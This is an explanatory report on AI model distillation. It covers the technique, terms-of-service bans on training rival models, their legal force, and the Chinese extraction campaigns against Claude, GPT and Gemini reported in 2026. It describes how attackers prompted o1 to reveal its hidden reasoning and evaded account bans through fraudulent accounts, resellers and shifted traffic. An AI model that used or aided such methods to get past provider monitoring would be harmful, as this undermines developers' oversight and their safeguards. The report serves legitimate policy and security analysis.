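# Restrictions on model distillation: why AI firms impose them and what they do to openness, oversight and research

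## What distillation is and how a firm can restrict it

Distillation trains one artificial intelligence model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and costs less to run. Researchers at Google named the technique in 2015, when its purpose was to shrink a company's own models. Firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic now sell access to their large language models through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on the firm's servers. Any customer, including a competitor, can train its own model on the answers it buys.

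The firms have responded with restrictions, and governments have begun to support them. In April 2026 the White House accused China of extracting American models' capabilities on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Scientists, auditors and small developers work with the same outputs as those who copy the models, so a step that makes a model harder to copy can also make it harder to study or build on.

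### Learning from probabilities

An image-recognition model computes a score for every possible label, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the tiny probabilities on the wrong labels contain much of what the model has learned. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. An ordinary training label gives only the correct answer, so Hinton and his colleagues trained the student to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities.

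To make the small probabilities count, they divided the scores by a number T, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher one flattens the result. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and scores cat 4, fox 2 and dog 0 (the animals come from an illustration by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*):

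| Temperature | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The order stays the same, but cat is now about 7 times as likely as dog, where before it was 55 times as likely.

Training then adjusts the student to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In one common form the loss is

$$L = T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\right) - \alpha \log q^{(1)}_{y}$$

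where $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $y$ for the correct label and $\alpha$ for a small weight. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only when teacher and student agree on every option. The gradients it produces shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises, and the factor $T^2$ makes up for that. The second term is ordinary training on the correct answer.

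Two students score the photograph. One copies the teacher's scores exactly, and the other swaps two of them, giving fox 0 and dog 2. Both give cat a probability of 0.87, so training on the correct label alone would not distinguish them. The second term, before weighting, is 0.14 for each. The first term is zero for the exact copy. For the student with the swapped scores, it is 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2, so raising the temperature roughly triples the penalty for the swap.

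Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a standard set of handwritten digits, where a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made the network too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits.

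### Learning from text alone

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Someone with access to the scores can train a student to match them at every step. Kim and Rush, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), used a cruder method for machine translation. They had the teacher translate the training sentences, then trained the student on the teacher's top-scoring translation of each as if it were the reference translation. Translation researchers also call the two approaches "soft" and "hard" distillation, according to the survey *KD4MT* (2026).

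For a customer of a commercial API, usually only the second approach is open. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, describe the position of anyone who wants to learn from GPT-5 or Claude: the API returns text, and the scores and internal workings stay with the firm. The loss is then the one used in ordinary language-model training, computed on the teacher's answers:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log q_\theta\!\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

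Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, and training averages it over all the collected answers.

In the photograph example, the teacher's output shrinks to the word "cat". The probabilities of 0.12 for fox and 0.02 for dog are gone, so training no longer penalizes a student that mixes up foxes and dogs. A customer could estimate the missing numbers by repeating the request, since a thousand samples would contain about 117 foxes and 16 dogs. But that takes a thousand requests for one set of three probabilities, and a paragraph of text has a new and much larger set at every token. A written explanation of why the animal is a cat and not a fox partly makes up for the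 loss by giving the student some of the missing information in words. This is one reason rivals value a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. Fang and colleagues note that intermediate steps can make learning easier for smaller models, but the steps may also be noisy or wordy, and a student that copies them exactly may pick up surface features without learning the underlying structure.

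Chen and colleagues identify two more weaknesses. The student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop. It also trains by continuing the teacher's text but in use continues its own, so an early mistake can disrupt everything after it. The teacher's text also mixes its decisions with its phrasing. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) finds that a small student performs considerably worse when it learns a stronger model's phrasing along with its choices.

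None of this is a strong defence for the teacher's owner, because researchers have found workarounds that need only text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when its answers passed for the teacher's. A student with 14 billion parameters scored comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat answers. Chen and colleagues instead showed the student its own earlier answers as examples of what to avoid. Their method matched or beat the first in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster.

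### Five thousand answers from o1

A small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows the whole process. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the use of American models, and its report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), highlights the project, which was done two years earlier. The teacher model was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and OpenAI keeps that reasoning hidden. The student models were versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

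Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, started with olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept those with numerical answers and removed any that needed a picture, asked for a proof or lacked a labelled answer. With careful prompting, they got o1 to write out long solutions even though its reasoning is hidden. They selected about 5,000 solutions in which the model reviewed and corrected its work, then had the cheaper GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. This gave them 10,750 question-and-response pairs across the two languages, on which they trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with ordinary next-token training.

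Although all the examples were mathematical, the student model's general answers improved. Three experts graded its replies to 100 everyday and planning questions, and the average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. The student had learned to work more slowly and self-critically, but had picked up very little information. Its accuracy on one set of short factual questions went from 10.58% to 10.41%. On a Chinese set it fell from 69.08% to 62.65%, partly because the model now simulated search engine queries and made up the results. A combined safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%.

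In a separate run, the team trained a mathematical version of Qwen and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, the AIME. It solved 13, while o1-preview, the early release of o1, solved 12 and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. A one-problem lead is too small to prove that the trained model was better than o1-preview. But the result does show that tens of thousands of bought answers, with no new training method, could bring an existing model to about the level of a product that OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

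*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) had already found a split between manner and knowledge. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers were fluent and confident but often wrong, and human graders liked them because they had ChatGPT's style. Imitation worked much better when students trained on one kind of factual question, where they closed most of the gap to ChatGPT. The human graders' response to style is also a reason for caution about the newer result with GPT-5-Chat, since an automatic grader of chat answers may reward style too.

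### Ordinary practice and its limits

Distillation is hard to restrict because most of the industry uses it, not just copyists. A very large model needs clusters of expensive chips to answer a single request, which is too expensive or too slow for many customers. Fang and colleagues describe a student model with 8 million parameters that predicts where in a cell a protein sits. Its accuracy is 0.75, compared with 0.81 and 0.80 for its two teachers, the larger of which is 150 times its size. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of abusing the method, acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. American security agencies also called the technique legitimate and useful in their September 2026 advisory against Chinese campaigns, according to Intelligence Community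 News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

The dispute is therefore over permission. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it. Firms call this "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation, or a "distillation attack", but they define it differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign, which would exclude a university team that collects 5,000 answers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a broader definition. It counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, and treats breach of a developer's terms as a common sign of adversarial distillation.

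Distillation does not give a student everything its teacher has. The student receives no parameters, and it learns only about the topics on which the teacher was questioned. A small student may lack the capacity for deep reasoning, however good its training data. Its developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. Huang and colleagues add that a student can never surpass its teacher. That is true of pure imitation, but a developer can then train the student further by other means. The White House memorandum of April 2026 said that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held. People also disagree about how much of China's progress came from the outputs of American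 models. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

### Restrictions and the reasons for them

A firm that wants to prevent unauthorised distillation, or make it less useful, can choose among six kinds of restriction:

- contract terms that forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs
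- access limits, such as identity checks or a refusal to sell in certain countries
- hidden reasoning, with a summary or nothing at all in place of the trace
- altered outputs, which serve the reader but teach a student less
- monitoring of traffic for signs of distillation, and bans on the accounts involved
- law and government action, from export controls to sanctions

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict distillation in their contract terms. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was also using access limits and monitoring, and was developing ways to alter its models' outputs. As Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that June, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

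The restrictions affect different people. A contract term affects only those who would do what it forbids, and only if they are honest or get caught. Hiding a model's reasoning affects every user. Monitoring is meant to single out people who are distilling the model, which is hard because a request made for distillation can look like any other. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. The purpose becomes clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every extraction method on its list also has benign uses. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts ordinary traffic from suspected distillation, will therefore sometimes flag a legitimate customer. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational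 accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most, so honest applicants in those groups now have to provide more proof.

Firms justify the restrictions in four ways:

- recovering investment, since a rival can otherwise obtain the same abilities for a fraction of the time and money
- safeguards, meaning the training and filters against serious harm, which a student is unlikely to inherit
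- national security, because foreign armed forces and intelligence services could use the copies, and because distillation weakens controls on chip exports
- not speeding up developers who take less care over safety

These reasons support different rules. The first applies to every competitor, even a scrupulous one. The second applies only where the student model could do real damage, and it no longer holds if the student's developer adds good safeguards. A ban on "competing" models reflects the commercial reason, because it covers rivals regardless of how dangerous their models are. The other reasons may still be sincere, but a firm that has all four has little incentive to say which one a given restriction depends on.

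### Four kinds of openness

Openness can mean at least four things, and a firm can offer any of them without the others, though arguments about the downsides of distillation restrictions often treat them as one. A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. It has usable outputs when people may do as they like with its answers, including training other models on them. Its reasoning is visible when users can read the reasoning trace itself rather than a rewritten summary. Its methods are published when the developer explains how it made the model in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

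With open weights, a developer does not depend on the firm and can run experiments on the model's insides that no API permits. Small companies and university groups that cannot afford to write training data by hand need usable outputs. For outside oversight, meaning checks on a model by people who do not work for its developer, visible reasoning can matter more than open weights or usable outputs, because an auditor who sees only the answer cannot tell how the model reached it. Published methods let other researchers build on a result without copying the model that produced it.

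When a firm restricts one kind of openness, another can also suffer. Huang and colleagues scored seven attempts to reproduce o1 on a 100-point transparency index they had devised. They gave their own project 79, including full marks for its account of its methods, and gave the others between 0 and 76. But they wrote in a footnote on the first page that, under OpenAI's terms of use, they would not fully disclose how they had distilled o1.

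## Terms of use that forbid training rival models on outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models' answers widely, but all three forbid customers to train competing models on those answers. Each firm has separate contracts for businesses and individuals, and the wording varies enough to change what different customers may do.

### The clauses of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's ban for business customers is the narrowest. Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, they may not use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. They may train a model that mainly sorts or labels data, such as a complaints filter, as long as they do not distribute or sell it. They may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models (train them further on chosen examples) through OpenAI's service. Both exceptions go back at least to the *Business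 Terms* (2023). OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, contain the ban without the exceptions.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid more. A customer may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", such as by training a competing model, or support anyone else's attempt to do so. Read literally, the ban covers a start-up whose coding assistant runs on Claude, since Anthropic sells a coding assistant too. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) broaden the example to include training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", but it is unclear whether that bans training every model or only those that compete.

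Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) set a fairly narrow rule, forbidding developers who use its Gemini models directly to develop models that compete with the service. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* are stricter, and bar customers from using output to create or improve models "similar to a Google Model", or to replace a Google model. Customers may distil through Google's own distillation feature, but Google owns the intellectual property in the student model. For individuals, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) once ruled out developing machine learning models of any kind. Google's general terms still bar people from using its AI-generated content for that purpose, according to a July 2026 record by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in such documents.

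For business customers, the main differences are these:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Developing competing models | Building any competing product, including a model | Developing similar or competing products or models; replacing a Google model |
| Allowed | Classifiers the customer keeps to itself; OpenAI's own fine-tuning | Non-competing models; anything Anthropic expressly approves | Google's own fine-tuning and distillation |
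| Academic exemption | None | None | None |
| Grounds for suspension | A violation | A reasonable belief that there is a violation | A suspected violation |

The bans apply to educational customers too. Both OpenAI's *Education Terms* and Anthropic's *K12 Terms* for schools include them.

None of the three contracts defines "competing". The closest thing to a definition is on an Anthropic help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, which says customers may train tools that classify, summarise or search text, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. A developer who relied on that list of permitted tools could still break two other rules on the page. The page opens by banning customers from training AI models without written permission, and it also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", which is how a summariser trained on Claude's summaries would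 use them.

The usual penalty is loss of the account, but the contracts differ more on damages. Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, so a team that bought $500 worth of answers in that time would owe at most $500 for breach. OpenAI has a similar cap, but it does not apply to wilful misconduct, so someone who deliberately distils its models could in principle face an unlimited claim. OpenAI can also claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the ban. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration but reserve the right to ask a court for an order to stop the breach.

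### Licences of open-weight models

Developers can avoid these contracts by downloading a teacher model and running it themselves, but the model's licence may still forbid training on its outputs. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its licence let developers modify the model but prohibited them from using it or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama itself and its derivatives.

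Meta lifted its ban on training other models on Llama's outputs when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In return, the new licence required anyone who distributed such a model to begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". The release included a version with 405 billion parameters, which was too large for most developers to run cheaply but useful as a teacher for smaller models.

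Google took another approach in its 2024 terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. If a developer trained a model on Gemma's outputs to make it perform like Gemma, Google treated that model as a derivative of Gemma, and the developer had to pass on Google's restrictions on use. Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 have no such conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and also expressly permitted distillation.

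### What legal force the terms have

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI can suspend a customer who trains a rival model, or start arbitration, but a stranger who finds the same answers on a public website has not agreed to its terms. Eric Hartford, who trains open models, relies on this point in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*. He argues that the user owns the output, may publish it under a permissive licence, and does not pass on OpenAI's restrictions with it.

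OpenAI's business agreement defines output as the response to the customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. A company with an OpenAI account could therefore argue that training on other people's published ChatGPT conversations does not break the ban on using output to train rival models. The person who published the conversations is in a weaker position, particularly if the purpose was to help someone build a competitor.

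To stop someone who never agreed to its terms, a firm would need a right that holds against everyone, and copyright is the obvious candidate. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) concludes that model outputs and weights are largely not copyrightable, which leaves it unclear whether there is anything to license. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025. OpenAI also assigns any rights it has in outputs to the customer unconditionally. Anthropic assigns them only to customers who comply with its terms, but this condition achieves little if the outputs are not copyrightable.

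Even the claim against the customer is uncertain. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called preemption, and courts disagree about when a contract claim does so. In 1996, an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence against a man who had copied telephone listings from a CD-ROM and put them online, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022, however, an appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted a contract claim against Google. The website Genius, which transcribes song lyrics it does not own, had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. An AI firm that sues over uncopyrightable text would rely on the first ruling and would have to distinguish its case from the second. Henderson and Lemley think the recent trend favours defendants, and that bans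 on competition are legally weaker than bans on harmful use.

Trade-secret law is also poorly suited to protecting model outputs. It covers valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and only against people who obtain it by improper means. American federal law does not treat reverse engineering as improper. An answer sold to a customer is hardly the seller's secret, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts both treat outputs as the customer's confidential information.

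A firm would have a better case if the buyer had lied to get access, because misrepresentation counts as improper means. The scale of the copying can also matter. In 2020, an appeals court in Atlanta held that rivals who used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a company's website could have misappropriated the database behind the quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. The same reasoning might apply to a rival that collects millions of answers through false accounts, though the firm would have to show which secret the answers revealed.

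When Henderson and Lemley wrote, people regularly broke model developers' terms, but no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce them; developers had only suspended accounts. They can do this without going to court, and it hurts customers whose products depend on the model. Finding the accounts that break the terms is harder, and firms now use classifiers to do it.

### Alpaca, Vicuna and academic datasets

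Researchers encountered the clause almost as soon as distilling chatbots became cheap. In March 2023, a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, which they made by training the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers. They had paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate this data. OpenAI's terms from that month, preserved in the public licence archive ScanCode LicenseDB (2023), banned using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI.

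The Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research and gave three reasons: Meta's licence for LLaMA was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models, and the group had not added adequate safeguards. It published the 52,000 examples under a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use. This was a cautious compromise, since OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial models, and a free model can compete with a paid one.

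Vicuna followed within weeks. Its developers, mostly from American universities, trained LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They had not bought the answers from OpenAI, so OpenAI had a weaker contractual claim against them. They still limited their online demonstration to non-commercial use, citing OpenAI's terms among other reasons. They did not release the conversations, so other researchers could use the model but could not repeat the training on the same data.

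Databricks, an American data company, is the clearest example of the extra work these terms create. It trained its first Dolly model on Stanford's examples in March 2023. Customers then asked whether they could use the model commercially, but OpenAI's terms stood in the way. Databricks asked its employees to write replacement examples and published about 15,000 of them in April, under a licence that allowed commercial use. With more than 5,000 employees, it could do this in a few weeks, but few university groups could.

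Developers who later used OpenAI's outputs read the same terms differently. In 2023 Hartford published several million answers from OpenAI's models under Apache 2.0, consistent with his view that the restrictions do not follow the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, was more careful in November 2024 when it released the training data for its Tülu 3 models, because GPT-4o had written some of that data. It used an open licence that requires attribution, but warned that some parts carried different licences, some of them non-commercial. The Shanghai group that distilled o1 withheld details of its method instead.

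If a university group wanted to train a small general-purpose model on examples written by Claude or GPT, and to publish both the examples and the model, a cautious university lawyer would probably object. The contracts have no exemption for research or for models that earn no money. OpenAI's exception for classifiers ends once the customer distributes them, even for free, which suggests that OpenAI regards giving a model away as a commercial threat. Anthropic lists general-purpose chatbots among its prohibited uses. Publishing the examples adds another risk, because Anthropic forbids customers to support another party's attempt to build a competitor.

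A university's lawyer would worry less about damages than about losing the account, particularly if the whole university shares it. The safe advice would be to ask for written permission or to use an open-weight teacher model whose licence allows the project. A study that only measures a model's answers and trains nothing would not breach this clause.

Henderson and Lemley count this effect on good-faith research among the reasons to make many of the terms unenforceable. The examples show that researchers held back data and methods and that one company paid to replace its data, but not how many projects never started. The clause also did not stop developers from training models on outputs. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) cites Alpaca and Vicuna as proof that small open models can gain substantial abilities from bought answers.

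### The consistency objection

AI firms trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking the writers, and many defend this in court as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Yet they forbid others to train on those models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this, in a passage that opens SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025). Lemley and Bryan Casey argued in *Fair Learning* (2021) that machine learning systems should generally be free to train on copyrighted material. He objects that the firms claim this freedom for themselves but deny it to their customers.

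Copyright protects the words of a novel but leaves abilities and methods free for others to copy. On that basis, a novelist has a stronger claim against an AI firm than the firm has against someone who distils its model. The firms can argue that a model trained on a million novels is not meant to replace any one of them, whereas a student model trained on Claude's answers may be meant to replace Claude. This argument has some force, since harm to the original's market matters in fair-use cases, but a chatbot that answers questions from newspaper articles can also take readers from the newspaper.

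The firms can also point to consent. Customers accept the terms before buying any answers, while most authors never made a contract with an AI company. This difference matters legally, and courts enforce terms that a user has actively accepted more readily than terms posted at the foot of a web page. Consent is a weaker answer to the moral complaint, because many websites forbade automated copying, and authors whose books reached the firms through pirate libraries had no chance to set terms. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

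Users' own data further complicates the appeal to consent. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on individual users' prompts and the answers they receive unless the users opt out. Google may use both from the free tier of its developer service. By default, then, these firms may train their next models on a user's conversations, but the user may not train a competing model on them. McCabe (2026) observes in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from accumulated learning. The contracts let customers keep the output but reserve much of that learning for the firm.

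Safety is the best reason for treating model outputs differently from novels, since training on a novelist's style doesn't make weapons more accessible. Besides the loss of safeguards, Anthropic warns on its help page that it cannot monitor how people use models trained on Claude's outputs. But it exempts models that do not compete, without requiring safeguards, and makes no general exception for careful competitors. Henderson and Lemley accept that weaker terms would leave firms with fewer tools against misuse, but they want legislators to decide which uses are harmful and restrict those.

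The objection is strong against a firm that calls distillation theft while defending its own training as fair. But it does not void the contract, because a seller can enforce a buyer's promise even if the seller is inconsistent.

### Customers who may not become rivals

A better legal argument against the clause is that it restrains competition. The companies best placed to build new models are often those that already use AI heavily and know where it fails. To buy the best models, they must promise not to use what they buy to compete with the seller. Google Cloud's version goes further and forbids customers to use outputs to replace a Google model. A company that pays Google to classify a million documents could not use the results to train its own classifier and stop paying. OpenAI's terms would allow a customer to do this if it did not share the classifier.

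Outside Europe, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts fall under California law, which voids agreements that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. Courts apply this rule strictly in disputes between employers and workers. But the state's Supreme Court decided in 2020 that judges should weigh a restraint's benefits to competition against its harms when the agreement is between businesses.

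The firms would have reasonable arguments under that test. If a developer could not stop buyers from using its model's answers to copy the model, it might charge more or not sell at all, which would hurt every customer. The ban also leaves rivals free to train on other data. Critics could answer that customers cannot avoid the ban by switching between the leading American suppliers, since Anthropic itself describes such restrictions as "standard practice across the AI industry". The case for the ban is also weaker where the customer's model would be small and specialised, because such a model could not threaten the investment in a frontier model.

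A court might strike out the clause, but only if someone brings a case, and customers who depend on the model have strong reasons not to. An unenforceable term can therefore deter people for years. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) considers two remedies, voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Penalties would matter more here, because a company that loses nothing when a court rejects a term can keep using it to discourage customers who never go to court.

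### Companies that broke the rule, and one that adopted it

American companies have trained on one another's outputs too. Databricks did so openly with its first Dolly model. Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University used OpenAI's models to write the training data for WizardLM, which Jiang lists alongside Alpaca and Vicuna. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so it may have had permission that others lacked. In March 2023, *The Information* reported that a Google engineer had warned colleagues against training the company's Bard chatbot on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. Google denied using the conversations.

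In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The dispute showed how a ban on building competing products can be enforced against a company that says it was only comparing models, though it did not establish that OpenAI had trained on Claude's answers.

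ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, broke the rule and then reportedly banned its own researchers from distilling competitors' models. In December 2023, *The Verge* reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models while developing its own, and OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance said it had used GPT-generated data early in the project and had removed it from its training data around the middle of that year. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting by *The Information* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, imposed the ban that year, which was before American threats of sanctions over distillation.

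Zhang reportedly accepted that the ban would slow progress. By August 2026, models from several smaller Chinese developers had overtaken ByteDance's. Anthropic had accused those developers, but not ByteDance, of distilling Claude. The ban may explain part of the gap, but rivals can also pull ahead through better methods or different priorities, and the public account does not show how much each contributed.

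## The extraction campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic made its accusations in two main rounds, neither of which named ByteDance. On 23 February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 September, it accused seven companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Anthropic does not define an exchange but presumably means one request and Claude's reply. Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust a company that competes with the ones it accuses.

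### The February disclosures

OpenAI and Google had both gone public 11 days earlier. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to Bloomberg in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. It had raised the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a think-tank brief published the day after the memo, called the conduct theft. That label assumes a right in model outputs that copyright law probably does not give.

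Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It reports that Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's full reasoning. It attributes such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but names none of them. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) cautions that this is Google's own assessment of threats to its products, with Google as both victim and hero.

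Google's analysts mentioned no country in their account of distillation, but other people soon cited Google for more than it had claimed. Wildeford and Bearman wrote in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that all three American firms had published evidence of campaigns by Chinese companies. Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony for a House hearing in April that Google had accused Chinese companies, and he cited Google's report.

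Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The announcement named DeepSeek first, although it accounted for less than 1% of the total. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, suggested in his newsletter Interconnects that this was because it is the company Americans know best.

The companies sought different capabilities from Claude. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools, at which Claude was unusually good. DeepSeek sought Claude's reasoning on many kinds of tasks and had it grade answers against a list of criteria, producing scores that can be used to train another model. DeepSeek also asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.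 Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Larger numbers in September

In a letter to senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Three months later, Anthropic published totals for five companies. The last column divides each total by the number of days in the period:

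| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies. It accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. It accused MiniMax of using a shell company to resell access to American models, and inferred that MiniMax did this to collect the customers' conversations.

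Alibaba's two totals overlap, so they cannot be added. Even if every exchange in the June letter took place in May or early June, more than 122 million others took place in the next eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Either the campaign accelerated after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found much traffic it had missed. In both cases, the bans were not keeping up. Anthropic acknowledged that when it banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

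An exchange is also a poor unit for measuring distillation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot used Claude to answer some of their own customers, and Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help write its model-development software. An engineer who has Claude fix a training program benefits from Claude without distilling it, and it is unclear how much such work the totals include.

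### Evidence that outsiders can and cannot check

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing network addresses and request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. In some cases, other AI firms had seen the same behavior from the same customers. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans.

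A match with a named employee is much better evidence than a match with a release schedule, since several companies may release models in the same month. But the accounts alone do not identify a company. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers, and one reseller may serve many organisations. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If it sorted that traffic incorrectly, it would count one company's requests towards another's total.

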